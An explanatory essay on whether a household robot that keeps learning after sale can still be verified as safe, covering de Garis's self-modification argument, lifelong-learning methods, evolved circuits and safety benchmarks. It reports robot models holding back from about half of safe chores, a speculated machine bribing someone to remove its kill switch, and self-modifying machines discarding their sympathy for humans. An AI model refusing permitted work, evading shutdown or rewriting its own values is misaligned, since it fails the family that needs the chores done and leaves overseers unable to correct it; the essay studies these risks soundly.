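# Can a Home Robot That Keeps Learning Be Verified as Friendly to Humans?

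## The question and its origin

A household robot does physical chores in a home, such as cleaning, fetching and carrying. Some designs also keep learning while in use, adjusting their own software, and in some proposals their circuits, to the rooms, objects and people around them. A manufacturer can test such a robot before selling it, but months of learning will change the robot, and it is unclear how far the original test results will still apply.

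Few families face this question yet. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most working robots as single-purpose industrial units that repeat one task. Humanoid robots are far less common. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and about 82,000 are projected to ship in 2026. Those that might someday tidy a home are prototypes. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted in the 2026 piece, expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years.

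Rachman and colleagues also calculate how reliable such a robot would have to be. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would presumably be harmless, such as dropping a sock or missing a crumb. A family that wanted no more than one mistake a year would need a robot that errs at most once in about 3.65 million movements.

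Suppose a 60 kg robot passed its factory tests and went to live with a family with a small child. Over a year in that home, it has learned where the mugs are, the quickest route to the sofa, and how promptly the parents like their tea. This afternoon it is carrying a mug of hot tea past the child, who is sitting on the floor. Can anyone show, from the year-old tests or by any other means, that the robot is friendly to that child now?

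### Three senses of "friendly"

The answer depends on what "friendly" means, and people use the word in at least three senses. In the narrowest, a friendly robot causes no physical injury. It does not walk into a child, fall on her or spill tea on her. Engineers can state this requirement in distances, speeds, forces and temperatures.

A robot can meet that requirement and still do something foolish. Suppose it passes the child at a safe distance, stays within every limit on speed and force, and sets the mug down on the edge of a low table, where she can reach it. The drink is hot, and toddlers pull at things. This is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what things are and mean. Putting metal in a microwave is another example. A robot that is friendly in this second sense avoids such hazards.

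The third sense concerns goals. In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather discuss a proposal from the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe for people. In that proposal, "friendly" machines have goals and values that include, for instance, sympathy towards humanity. For the robot with the tea, this means its goals must still rank the child's safety above quick delivery, even after a year in which the parents praised quick delivery.

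### De Garis's argument

The worry about what a home robot learns after factory testing comes, in roughly this form, from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build artificial brains. In *The Artilect War* (2001), de Garis imagined critics of future "homebots" asking how anyone can be sure that factories test the robots fully. The critics also ask how, if the robots' circuits change with daily experience, anyone can be sure that what the robots learn will stay "compatible with the need to be friendly to humans".

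He gave these lines to the Terrans, his name for the future opponents of very intelligent machines. The lines appear under a heading about the fear of difference, which he considered one of the less rational Terran arguments. His Terrans even say it hardly matters whether the fear is well founded. But he shared the underlying doubt, and his reasons for it predate the book.

De Garis wrote the essay *The 21st. Century Artilect* in May 1989, and a philosophy journal printed it the following year (De Garis, 1990). In it he coined the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine far more intelligent than people. He accepted that engineers would build machines that show real intelligence and remain totally obedient. He worried about a machine clever enough to modify itself by trying out new structures and keeping the ones that work.

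De Garis argued, roughly, that any machine has top-level structures that govern the rest, and nothing higher in the machine evaluates them. If the machine changes those structures, it has no standard left for telling whether the change was an improvement. Living things face the same problem, and their standard is survival. De Garis thought it just possible that a self-modifying machine would have no other standard. People cannot judge the change either, because working out what a change to the machine's "brain" implies would take a greater intellect than theirs, so they can only watch what happens. The machine's "moral circuits" may change, so that it loses whatever sympathy for humans its makers gave it.

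The book also gives an engineer's reason for expecting this. De Garis built his neural circuits by what he called evolutionary engineering, first in simulation and later directly in reprogrammable chips. The procedure generates many variants of a circuit, scores each on a task, keeps the best, alters those at random and repeats. Because it selects only on the score, it can produce circuits more complicated than anything a person could design, and their maker need not understand them. De Garis wrote that he usually did not try to. With patience he might have traced how a single circuit worked, but that would have helped him little in designing the next one. "Analysis is possible, prediction is difficult," he concluded. He saw no other way to build a machine on the scale of the human brain, which has roughly a quadrillion connections between its cells.

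His testimony about single modules is credible because he did the work himself, but his claims about whole brains are extrapolation. By his own account, he had no finished artificial brain to show in 2001, and his modules did not always evolve as he wanted.

### Asimov's laws and the lowest-level program

An obvious reply is to build the friendliness in. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories Three Laws: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless that would break the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that would break either of the first two. Even in the stories, the laws are less secure than their reputation suggests. The New Atlantis, discussing a sceptical piece by the technology writer Aaron Saenz, credits him with recognising that Asimov was exploring whether the laws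 were adequate.

De Garis had rejected them in 1989 as unsuitable for machines that make random changes to themselves. A correspondent later proposed a more technical version, and de Garis printed the exchange in his book. The correspondent wrote that every computer has a basic program, the BIOS, that links its hardware to its operating system, and suggested putting "respect for humanity" in the BIOS of the earliest machines and letting it copy itself into each later generation.

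De Garis answered that rules of this kind might suit fairly simple machines that engineers design from a blueprint, but that nobody would design an artificial brain that way. The maker of an evolved brain, he argued, gives up hope of fully understanding it and can only learn from experience how it behaves. He added that even if engineers did manage to put in a prohibiting circuit, random mutations in the instructions for growing circuits would change the circuits and therefore the behaviour, and that a machine that became smart enough could undo the programming.

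In the last two answers, a machine can lose a rule either through blind mutation or by deliberately changing itself. On deliberate change, Blake and colleagues argue in *Robot Ethics* that a machine able to rewrite itself might change some of its goals to pursue others. They think an inserted directive to feel sympathy for humanity would probably be among the first to go, because it would fit poorly with the rest of the machine's alien nature. Their remedy is to give machines a nature like ours and treat them as equals, though they admit this guarantees nothing. *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of the Human Race* similarly argues that a system's successive updates to itself could overwrite a rule such as "do not kill". All of these works present arguments about what could happen, and none reports an experiment.

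For the robot with the tea, blind loss seems a much more immediate danger than deliberate removal, which requires a machine that represents its own rules and acts to change them. A year of small adjustments towards faster service could gradually reduce the robot's caution around children without any part of it aiming at that result.

The correspondent's idea is also more workable than de Garis allowed. De Garis's reply about mutation assumes that the process of change can alter the rule, but a manufacturer can store a program in memory that the learning software cannot write to. The weak point is the rule the correspondent wanted to store there, "respect for humanity", because a low-level program can check something like the arm's maximum speed but not respect. An ordinary BIOS also does most of its work while the computer starts up, so this safeguard would have to be designed to keep running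 while the robot moves.

### Household robots in the book

De Garis wrote mainly about machines that would exceed human intelligence by a factor of "trillions of trillions" or more. He expected people to fight a war over whether to build them, with billions of deaths. In his account, household robots matter mostly because they get smarter every year and alarm their owners. A later conference paper with the same title as his book, *The Artilect War*, mentions them as little more than an example in brackets. He held to the larger thesis for decades. *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (33rd Square, 2012) reports an essay in which he called the Singularity Institute delusional about machines of greater than human intelligence. Applying his argument to a home robot therefore uses it much more narrowly than he intended.

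The 2001 book is less gloomy about home robots than it is elsewhere. It describes robots that begin by vacuuming and sweeping, later obey spoken commands and explain themselves, and eventually become as common and as expensive as cars. De Garis thought early artificial brains would be reasonably predictable. He expected companies to test household machines very thoroughly because they would have too much to lose otherwise, and he doubted that the first serious accident would happen in a home.

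He makes several complaints about factory testing. One is that with a brain of massive complexity it will be "virtually impossible to test everything", which would be true even of a robot that learned nothing after its sale. Another, which he attributes to the Terrans, is that testing a machine of human-level intelligence is dangerous because it might get out of control during the test. That concern doesn't apply to a robot handling a mug. Only the question about homebots whose circuits change with experience concerns what happens after the test.

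He also proposed that manufacturers build homebots without much physical strength, so that a machine that went wrong could not hurt anyone by force. He pointed out, though, that a weak robot could still poison its owners by pouring dangerous chemicals into their drinks. He imagined an evil machine doing this on purpose, but a robot with friendly goals could also do it if it had learned the wrong thing about an unlabelled bottle.

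### The argument in three premises

Without the godlike machines, the argument comes down to this:

1. A test describes the machine in the state in which somebody tested it.
2. Learning then changes that state.
3. Nobody can predict the change or set bounds on it.

If all of this is true, the factory results no longer describe the robot the family has, so the family has no grounds for relying on them.

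Hardly anyone would dispute that a test describes the state tested. The manufacturer partly controls whether that state changes, since it could give up the benefits of learning and sell the robot with a frozen model, one whose parameters stay fixed during use. The argument depends most on the third premise. If the year at home had changed only the robot's record of where the mugs are, the factory's results on how quickly it stops for a child would still hold.

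Setting bounds on how a robot changes, which means knowing what it will not do whatever it has learned, is also different from predicting what it will do. De Garis makes a good case that people cannot predict the behaviour of a large evolved circuit. His case against bounds is weaker, because it depends on either random mutation that reaches every part of the machine or an intelligence great enough to undo its programming. When another correspondent suggested putting a bomb under human control inside each machine, de Garis objected that a network would be too costly to destroy and that a clever machine might bribe somebody to remove the bomb. He conceded that the bomb might work for an isolated machine.

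His own precaution is also a bound. A motor that cannot deliver more than a certain force limits how hard the arm can strike, whatever the software does. His conclusion is therefore too strong, at least for injuries from blows. It is harder to refute for other harms. A weak arm can still spill scalding tea or leave it on a low table, and a 60 kg robot can still fall on a child. Bounding the robot's goals would require showing that its values survive the changes it makes to itself, which is a problem in mathematical logic as much as in engineering.

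Engineers could try to establish such a bound by testing or by proof. Testing means running the robot in chosen situations and recording what it does, for example on a thousand walks past a child-sized dummy. The results apply to the version of the robot that was tested, and conclusions about other situations rest on statistics or judgement. A proof uses a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings to show that a requirement holds in every situation the description covers. It might show that the robot always stops before touching a child, provided that its sensors detect the child at two metres and its brakes work to specification. A proof can cover an unlimited number of untested situations, but its guarantee may not hold for the real robot if the description is wrong.

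Both are forms of verification, which means showing that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Monitoring means that a person or a device watches the robot in use and steps in when something looks wrong. Unlike a test done last year, it deals with the robot as it is today, after all its learning. But the monitor has to recognise the danger in time, and somebody has to verify the monitor. For example, a monitor that halts the robot whenever the child comes within a metre won't protect the child from the tea that the robot has already put down.

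## What changes in a home robot after it is sold

De Garis's second premise, that learning changes the machine, does not yet apply to most humanoid robots. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on robots that improve after delivery. It reports that engineers usually train a robot's models in advance and then freeze them, although the rooms, the chores and the robot's own body keep changing for years. Most robots also discard much of what their cameras and joint sensors record.

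Researchers have several reasons for wanting a robot that keeps learning.

### Why a robot would learn at home

Mendez Mendez (2023), in *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*, finds problems with three ways of training a home robot in advance. If it were trained separately for every chore, it would start each one from nothing, without using what it already knew about plates or the house. Training it on all the chores together would work only if somebody could list them beforehand. The third way is to train a very large model on masses of data. Mendez Mendez expects home robots to start from such a model, but he objects that this training assumes the world stays the same. Families buy new appliances, move the furniture, move house and change their minds about what they want done. The robot changes too, because its motors degrade and somebody may fit better sensors. He adds that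 even the most advanced models often fail, and that a robot working in a home gets feedback it could use to correct its mistakes.

Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI for robotics?*, also doubt that anyone can collect enough data in advance. Companies can hire many people to demonstrate well-defined tasks, but Billard and colleagues expect these demonstrations to be less complex than what people do at home. They list lifelong learning with guaranteed safety among the main long-term challenges in robotics.

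The argument for learning after sale is weaker for variety than for change. A frozen robot can cope with a good deal of variety if its training was varied enough. DoorMan, a controller in the survey, learned entirely from artificial images with randomised details, then opened a range of real doors without real-world practice. But in a comparison of visual models on 17 tasks, the leading model, VC-1, matched or beat the best reported results only after engineers adapted it to the task. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a robot's perception must keep adapting after delivery. That goes a little further than the finding, because a manufacturer could adapt the model before sale for any task it knew about.

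If the family in the tea example buys a new kettle, a robot trained on hundreds of kettles could probably use it. But no advance training could teach the robot that Grandmother has moved in and takes her tea at four, or that its left elbow has started to stick.

### Five parts and two loops

Nguyen and colleagues represent a robot in use as a state of five things that can change, s = (π, Φ, M, W, B).

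- The policy, π, turns observations into movements. It determines how fast the arm swings when the hand is holding a full mug.
- Perception, Φ, turns camera images and other readings into an estimate of what is around the robot, including whether the shape on the floor is a child or a cushion.
- Memory, M, holds a library of skills, a record of past experience and a world model, which is a learned simulator that predicts what will follow from an action.
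- The planning workflow, W, breaks a request such as "bring us tea" into steps.
- The body model, B, is the software's description of the robot itself: its shape, its calibration and the condition of its sensors and motors.

A fast loop runs in milliseconds to seconds. At each tick the robot takes in an observation x and the policy produces an action, a = π(x), while all five parts stay as they are. A slow loop runs over hours to months and changes the parts. It takes the current state, the experience e that the robot has collected, and the settings θ of the learning procedure, and it produces a new state:

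s(next) = E(s, e, θ)

Here E is the updating procedure. The settings θ can also change, through an even slower process, so a robot may alter how it learns as well as what it has learned. This is the closest the survey comes to de Garis's worry about a machine that changes the structures governing the rest of it.

The factory tested only the first state in this sequence. If the robot updates itself every night, it will go through 365 more states in a year.

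How much an update disturbs the rest of the robot depends on how separate its five parts are. Mendez Mendez favours building robots from modules, so that a robot learning to set the table would update only the modules needed for that task. But in his own example, a robot that washes dishes and sets tables can use one plate detector for both, so an improvement learned at the sink also helps at the table. An error learned at the sink would presumably carry over too. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that a change to one of the five parts can affect another, since a new sensor on the hand changes what the robot can perceive and may therefore require a different policy.

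They also say what a good update would be. Each turn of the slow loop earns the usefulness of the chores done in that period, less two costs:

value = usefulness − (ρ₁ × D) − (ρ₂ × R)

D is the penalty for changing the robot faster than anyone can verify the changes, R is the penalty for losing abilities it already had, and the two ρs are weights. The robot's lifetime score adds up these values, with later ones discounted. Suppose that a new way of carrying tea brings 5 points of usefulness, with D at 2 and R at 4. If both weights are 1, the total is 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, and the robot should keep its old habit. If the weight on R is instead a half, the total is 5 − 2 − 2 = +1, and the robot should adopt the new one. Whoever sets the weights therefore has much influence over how the robot changes. The survey treats safety separately, as a condition that every state must meet, so no amount of usefulness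 can make up for violating it.

The slow loop also needs a trigger. A monitor called RAPT checks for departures from the robot's normal behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues report a false alarm in 0.5% of episodes. If a home robot did 50 chores a day and each counted as an episode, it would raise a false alarm about once every four days, and each one could start an unnecessary update. The survey finds no comparable signal for a change in what people want. The robot cannot easily tell that the parents who praised quick delivery last year would now prefer it to slow down.

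### From stored settings to self-written rewards

Researchers have tried changes ranging from those that need almost no initiative from the robot to those the robot makes almost entirely on its own. Nguyen and colleagues report the results below, which come from laboratory experiments or simulations.

The mildest change alters a stored setting and leaves every learned parameter alone. GentleHumanoid, a controller tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid, takes a force limit as one of its inputs. During training, the limit varied between 5 newtons, gentle enough to hold a balloon, and 15, strong enough to help someone stand up. In tests, the arm gave way at about 10 newtons, compared with 24.6 and 51.1 under two more rigid controllers. A family could quickly change such a setting and change it back. However, the setting is still an input to a learned policy, which may not follow it exactly, so a lower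 setting does not guarantee a lower force.

A robot can also store what it learns about each task in a growing memory, as LEGION does. A language model turns the instruction into numbers. LEGION combines these with what the robot observes, then groups the task with similar ones or creates a new entry. An unfamiliar task gets its own entry, so it does not overwrite the old ones. Over ten manipulation tasks given one after another, the robot succeeded 84% of the time on average, with a forgetting score of 0.0. LEGION also keeps training its policy, so someone who inspected only the memory would miss part of the change.

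Small add-on modules change more, because they alter how the robot moves. SkillsCrafter keeps a large model frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each new skill. It requires part of each adapter to be mathematically independent of the earlier ones, so that learning to wipe a table interferes as little as possible with pouring a drink. Across 18 skills, it succeeded 52.0% of the time with 16.0% forgetting of earlier skills, compared with 50.0% and 20.8% for the strongest rival method of combining adapters.

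Nguyen and colleagues see the field moving towards small, reversible modules of this kind and away from changes to the main model. That should help with verification, since removing a module restores the robot that the factory tested. While a module is installed, it and the main model together produce the robot's movements, but the factory's results cover only the main model.

Reinforcement learning on the robot gives it more freedom. The robot tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its policy to score higher. In the DayDreamer experiments, a four-legged robot learned from scratch to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or anyone setting it back on its feet. When researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up after hard ones. A world model made this possible by generating many imagined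 movements from each real one for the robot to practise on. An hour of falling over is reasonable for a small robot in a laboratory, but a 60 kg humanoid learning this way at home could injure a toddler.

Other researchers reduce the risk by having a person help. In HIL-SERL, a method for robot arms, the arm starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and an operator corrects it as it practises. The arm reached 100% success on its tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. Without the corrections, success fell to 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. In a home, the parents would presumably have to correct the robot, so its behaviour would depend on how patient and consistent they were.

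The most autonomous robots write their own rewards or choose their own tasks. Eureka gives a language model the code of a simulated environment and has it write reward functions, also in code. It trains a robot with each candidate, compares the results and revises the code, then repeats the process. Across 29 environments and 10 kinds of robot body, its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. RoboGen also proposes the tasks, builds simulated scenes to practise them in and picks a learning method for each.

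A reward written as code is easier to check than a change spread through millions of parameters, because an engineer can read it line by line. But someone has to read it, and a readable reward can still be a bad one. For example, if the code counts only cups delivered per hour, the child has no effect on the score.

### Changes in the home and changes from the factory

Nguyen and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it draws on experience, lasts, and comes from a mechanism that lets the robot explore, reflect or reconfigure itself. An upgrade planned and carried out by the manufacturer's engineers would fail the last condition, although it may change the robot just as much. A robot whose parameters stay frozen in the home can gain new abilities only through fleet updates.

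Computing power partly determines where a robot can learn. One method in the survey trains a humanoid to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics processor, which a household could own. SONIC, a model that lets a humanoid follow many kinds of motion command, took 21,000 processor-hours to train, or almost two and a half years on a single processor. So small corrections could plausibly happen at home, while large models will probably continue to learn in data centres.

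Where the robot learns matters for verification mainly because it affects how many versions there are to test. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots in homes. If it trains centrally and sends out a monthly update, it has 12 versions to test in a year, and each result applies to the software in every robot. If each robot learns by itself every night, there are 365,000 versions in a year, and the manufacturer can infer little about the next from testing one. Mendez Mendez envisions a mixture, in which each robot specialises in its own household and also passes what it learns to a system shared with other robots. The manufacturer could then test the shared part centrally, but the combination of shared and local learning would still differ from home to home.

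A company's claim that its robot "learns in real time" could refer to any of these arrangements, or to adaptation that leaves no lasting change. SplitAdapter, for example, helps a humanoid carry loads of different weights, which would look like learning to someone watching, but the robot's parameters do not change. It continually estimates how heavy the object is and how the robot's movements differ from those expected, and feeds both estimates to a frozen policy. With a 6 kg load, heavier than any in its training, it completed 93.3% of full tasks, against 60% for a simpler adapter.

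To settle the matter, documents would need to specify which parameters change, on which computer, and whether the change survives a restart. An owner could find out some of this without them. A system like SplitAdapter should lose its estimates when the robot restarts and have to form them again. An improvement that survives a restart in a robot kept offline throughout must have been stored locally, while improvements that appear only after a download were probably learned elsewhere.

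### Robots that change their own circuits

The changes described so far alter stored numbers but not the wiring. De Garis's homebots had circuits that changed with experience, which is possible with a chip called a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA. An FPGA is a grid of small logic units. Bits in a memory on the chip determine what each unit does and which neighbours it connects to, so writing new bits produces a different circuit. De Garis and Korkin recount in *An artificial brain* (2001) that de Garis heard about these chips in 1992 and realised that if a chip could accept random bits safely, his trial-and-selection procedure could run on real circuits at electronic speed.

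De Garis and Michael Korkin, a hardware engineer, built their plans around a machine containing 72 FPGAs. It grew artificial nerve cells inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 positions and could evolve one module in about a second, trying around 100 candidates at a time over several hundred generations. De Garis said in *Times Higher Education* that 99% of the random mutations lower the score. They planned to evolve up to 64,000 modules, with about 75 million artificial neurons in all, to control a robot kitten with 23 motors, and household cleaning robots might follow.

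A person chose each module's function, the machine evolved the module, and the finished circuit went into ordinary memory. The machine would switch to a second mode and run the brain only when all the modules were ready. De Garis and Korkin don't describe evolving the circuits again once the kitten is moving. In that respect, the planned kitten was like today's frozen robots and unlike the homebots of *The Artilect War*.

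Other researchers did want circuits that change in use. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2000) argued in *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays* that evolvable hardware suits machines whose tasks or surroundings change or whose parts fail, because it can rearrange itself without help. A review, *Going back to our roots*, mentions robot controllers that evolved on FPGAs while in operation, and a single chip holding both the reconfigurable logic and the evolutionary procedure. A robot with such a chip could literally modify its own circuits.

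The best-known experiment on evolved circuits shows a further problem that would arise even if the circuit never changed again. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set out to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a 10 × 10 corner of an FPGA described by 1,800 bits. Many people thought this was impossible because the circuit had no clock or outside components to time the tones, and each of its 100 cells reacted in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to distinguish.

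Thompson used the same kind of evolutionary procedure as de Garis, starting with 50 random bit strings. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of two different tones, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the tones. After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as the tone changed. The run took two to three weeks.

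He then tested which cells mattered by fixing them at constant values, one after another, and keeping each one fixed if the performance did not suffer. Thirty-two cells remained unfixed. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, but fixing one of these made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic effects. Human designers avoid such interactions. They divide a circuit into modules, limit how the modules affect each other and usually keep them in step with a clock, so that they can predict what the chip will do from a diagram of its logic. Evolution selected circuits only by their score, so the circuits could use any physical effect in the silicon that improved it.

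Thompson asked whether the same 1,800 bits would work on another chip of the same model, but he tested an easier case by loading the circuits into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when he warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

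Later retellings make the result more dramatic. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, states that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. That is quite likely, given what happened when Thompson moved the circuit a short distance, but he did not try it on a second chip in this experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a repeat of the experiment on a current chip that also produced a working tone detector, so the basic result does not depend on 1990s hardware.

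A circuit like Thompson's would be difficult to copy from one home robot to another. On an ordinary digital processor, a learned policy is a list of numbers, and the same numbers should give the same computation on every chip of that type. A manufacturer can therefore test one robot's software and apply the result to the rest, as long as it allows for differences between their motors and sensors. It couldn't rely on this with Thompson's kind of circuit, because two robots could hold identical bits and still behave differently. Temperature could also matter, so a robot that passed its test in a cool factory might work less well beside a hot oven.

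Some chips that learn on the device could raise a similar problem. In one approach, each connection in a neural network is a small piece of material whose electrical resistance represents the connection's strength, and learning changes that resistance. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff built a learning machine from cells whose resistance changed as copper plated onto them. If the pieces vary slightly from chip to chip, the same training may leave two chips in different states, and copying one chip's settings to another may not reproduce its behaviour exactly. A chip that learns by changing numbers in digital memory avoids this problem, although its contents will still come to differ from those of other chips.

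Thompson's proposed remedy for evolved circuits was to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would survive. He thought there was good reason to expect this to help, but warned that success was not certain, because no set of trials could include every combination of conditions a circuit might meet.

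## What a factory test can show

A factory test is any trial or inspection the manufacturer completes before the robot reaches its user. Some measure the robot's body, and others examine the model that controls it. Some of these tests establish much more than others, even for a robot that never learns after its sale.

### Testing the body

To test force, an engineer has the robot's arm strike or press on a sensor and records the peak. To test stability, the engineer pushes the robot while it stands, walks and carries a load, perhaps on a rug or a slope, and notes when it falls. The engineer also checks whether current leaks into the casing and whether the batteries overheat.

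A stopping test measures how far the robot travels after it receives the signal to stop. Suppose the robot with the tea walks at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 0.5 metres before it starts to brake and 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while braking, so it needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the child crawls into its path closer than that, the robot will reach her before it stops.

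Standards for industrial robots already cover many physical hazards, and ISO/TS 15066 gives early guidance on limiting the force of robots that work beside people. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

If a robot's force is limited by a weak motor, that limit still holds after the robot learns. Test results on stability and stopping are less likely to hold, because a humanoid relies on its controller for balance and may fall over if someone cuts the power. For example, a robot that learns a quicker way to carry tea may walk differently, and the factory's results on its balance may then no longer apply.

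### Testing judgement

None of these measurements would show whether the robot can recognise that hot tea shouldn't be left within a toddler's reach. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a test of this ability, called ASIMOV, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They point out that there are too many common-sense rules of this kind to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. ASIMOV gives a situation and an instruction to a model that might control a robot, and the model must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. The researchers took some situations from hospital injury reports and others from pictures of ordinary homes and offices, which they made more dangerous with an image generator, for instance by adding a small child next to the robot. The highest agreement with human judgements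 was 84.3%, from a model given a written list of rules to follow.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the test. One of its examples of common sense is not to hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Given written descriptions of 319 situations, the three leading models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would affect the risk was 74%.

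The models did worse when they watched the scene, as a robot would, than when they read about it. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Jindal and colleagues also asked the models for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer, which is the time the robot with the tea takes to walk half a metre.

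In another part of the test, the models received a picture and a list of the robot's physical limits, such as a 20 kg maximum load, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller and faster models, the kind that fits on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,632 tasks. In each task, the model sees one image or a sequence of images and chooses whether to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To earn credit, it must choose the right response, identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences.

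On single images, Opus 5.5 chose the right response in 72.6% of tasks, and in 69.6% it also identified the hazard. In roughly a fifth of those 69.6%, it didn't propose an adequate way to handle the hazard. A comparable mistake with the tea would be to recognise that the child might burn herself and then move the mug to the other end of the same low table.

Much of the shortfall came from excessive caution. Opus 5.5 went ahead in only 4.6% of the single-image tasks that called for an intervention, but it held back in 49.2% of the safe ones. A family would soon tire of a robot that held back from about half of its safe chores. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model made for robots, had the opposite fault and went ahead in 88.3% of the sequences that called for an intervention. After Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, the models no longer went ahead in any sequence that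 called for an intervention, but they held back in 71.9% of the safe ones.

Other researchers put a model in charge of a simulated household and watch what it does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several of these tests. SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks, of which 450 are hazardous, and the models rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. IS-Bench has 161 household scenarios and checks whether the model takes precautions in the right order. Models prompted to reason about safety acted more safely but completed fewer tasks.

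The newest test of this kind is ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) introduced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures, among other things, whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that one of the models released the same day as the test halts a humanoid when somebody is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear.

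Google DeepMind is more cautious elsewhere. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which seems to rule out tasks such as carrying hot tea past a toddler.

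Even a perfect score on these tests would not verify the whole robot, because they mostly examine its model. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but does not certify the complete system. For example, a model can recognise that a mug is hot, but a worn gripper can still drop it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports no known benchmark that scores how well real robots carry out what real users want over repeated sessions.

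### Counting hours without harm

A benchmark score is the share of questions a model answered correctly, but the family wants to know how often the robot will hurt someone. The most direct way to find out is to run finished robots in realistic homes and count the harms.

Suppose the robots run for n hours and harm nobody. If harms happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the luckier the manufacturer would have to be. To find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, set the probability to 0.05:

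e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n clean hours, the manufacturer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n per hour. The 95% describes the test method, meaning that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean.

If the target is, for illustration, one harm per million hours, the test needs 3 million hours without a harm. That would take one robot 342 years. A thousand robots running day and night could finish in 3,000 hours, or 125 days, which is expensive but possible. Even this target would allow many harms. If the roughly 82,000 humanoids projected to ship in 2026 each worked four hours a day in homes, they would work about 120 million hours a year and could cause about 120 harms a year while still meeting the target.

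A robot that only just met the target would also probably fail the test, since it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a harm. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot would need a true rate of about one harm in 28 million hours. If one harm occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the thousand robots would need 198 days instead of 125 to support the same claim.

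*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles might be enough to test for those. Similarly, a manufacturer could learn fairly quickly how often a home robot bruises someone, but learning how often it kills someone would take much longer.

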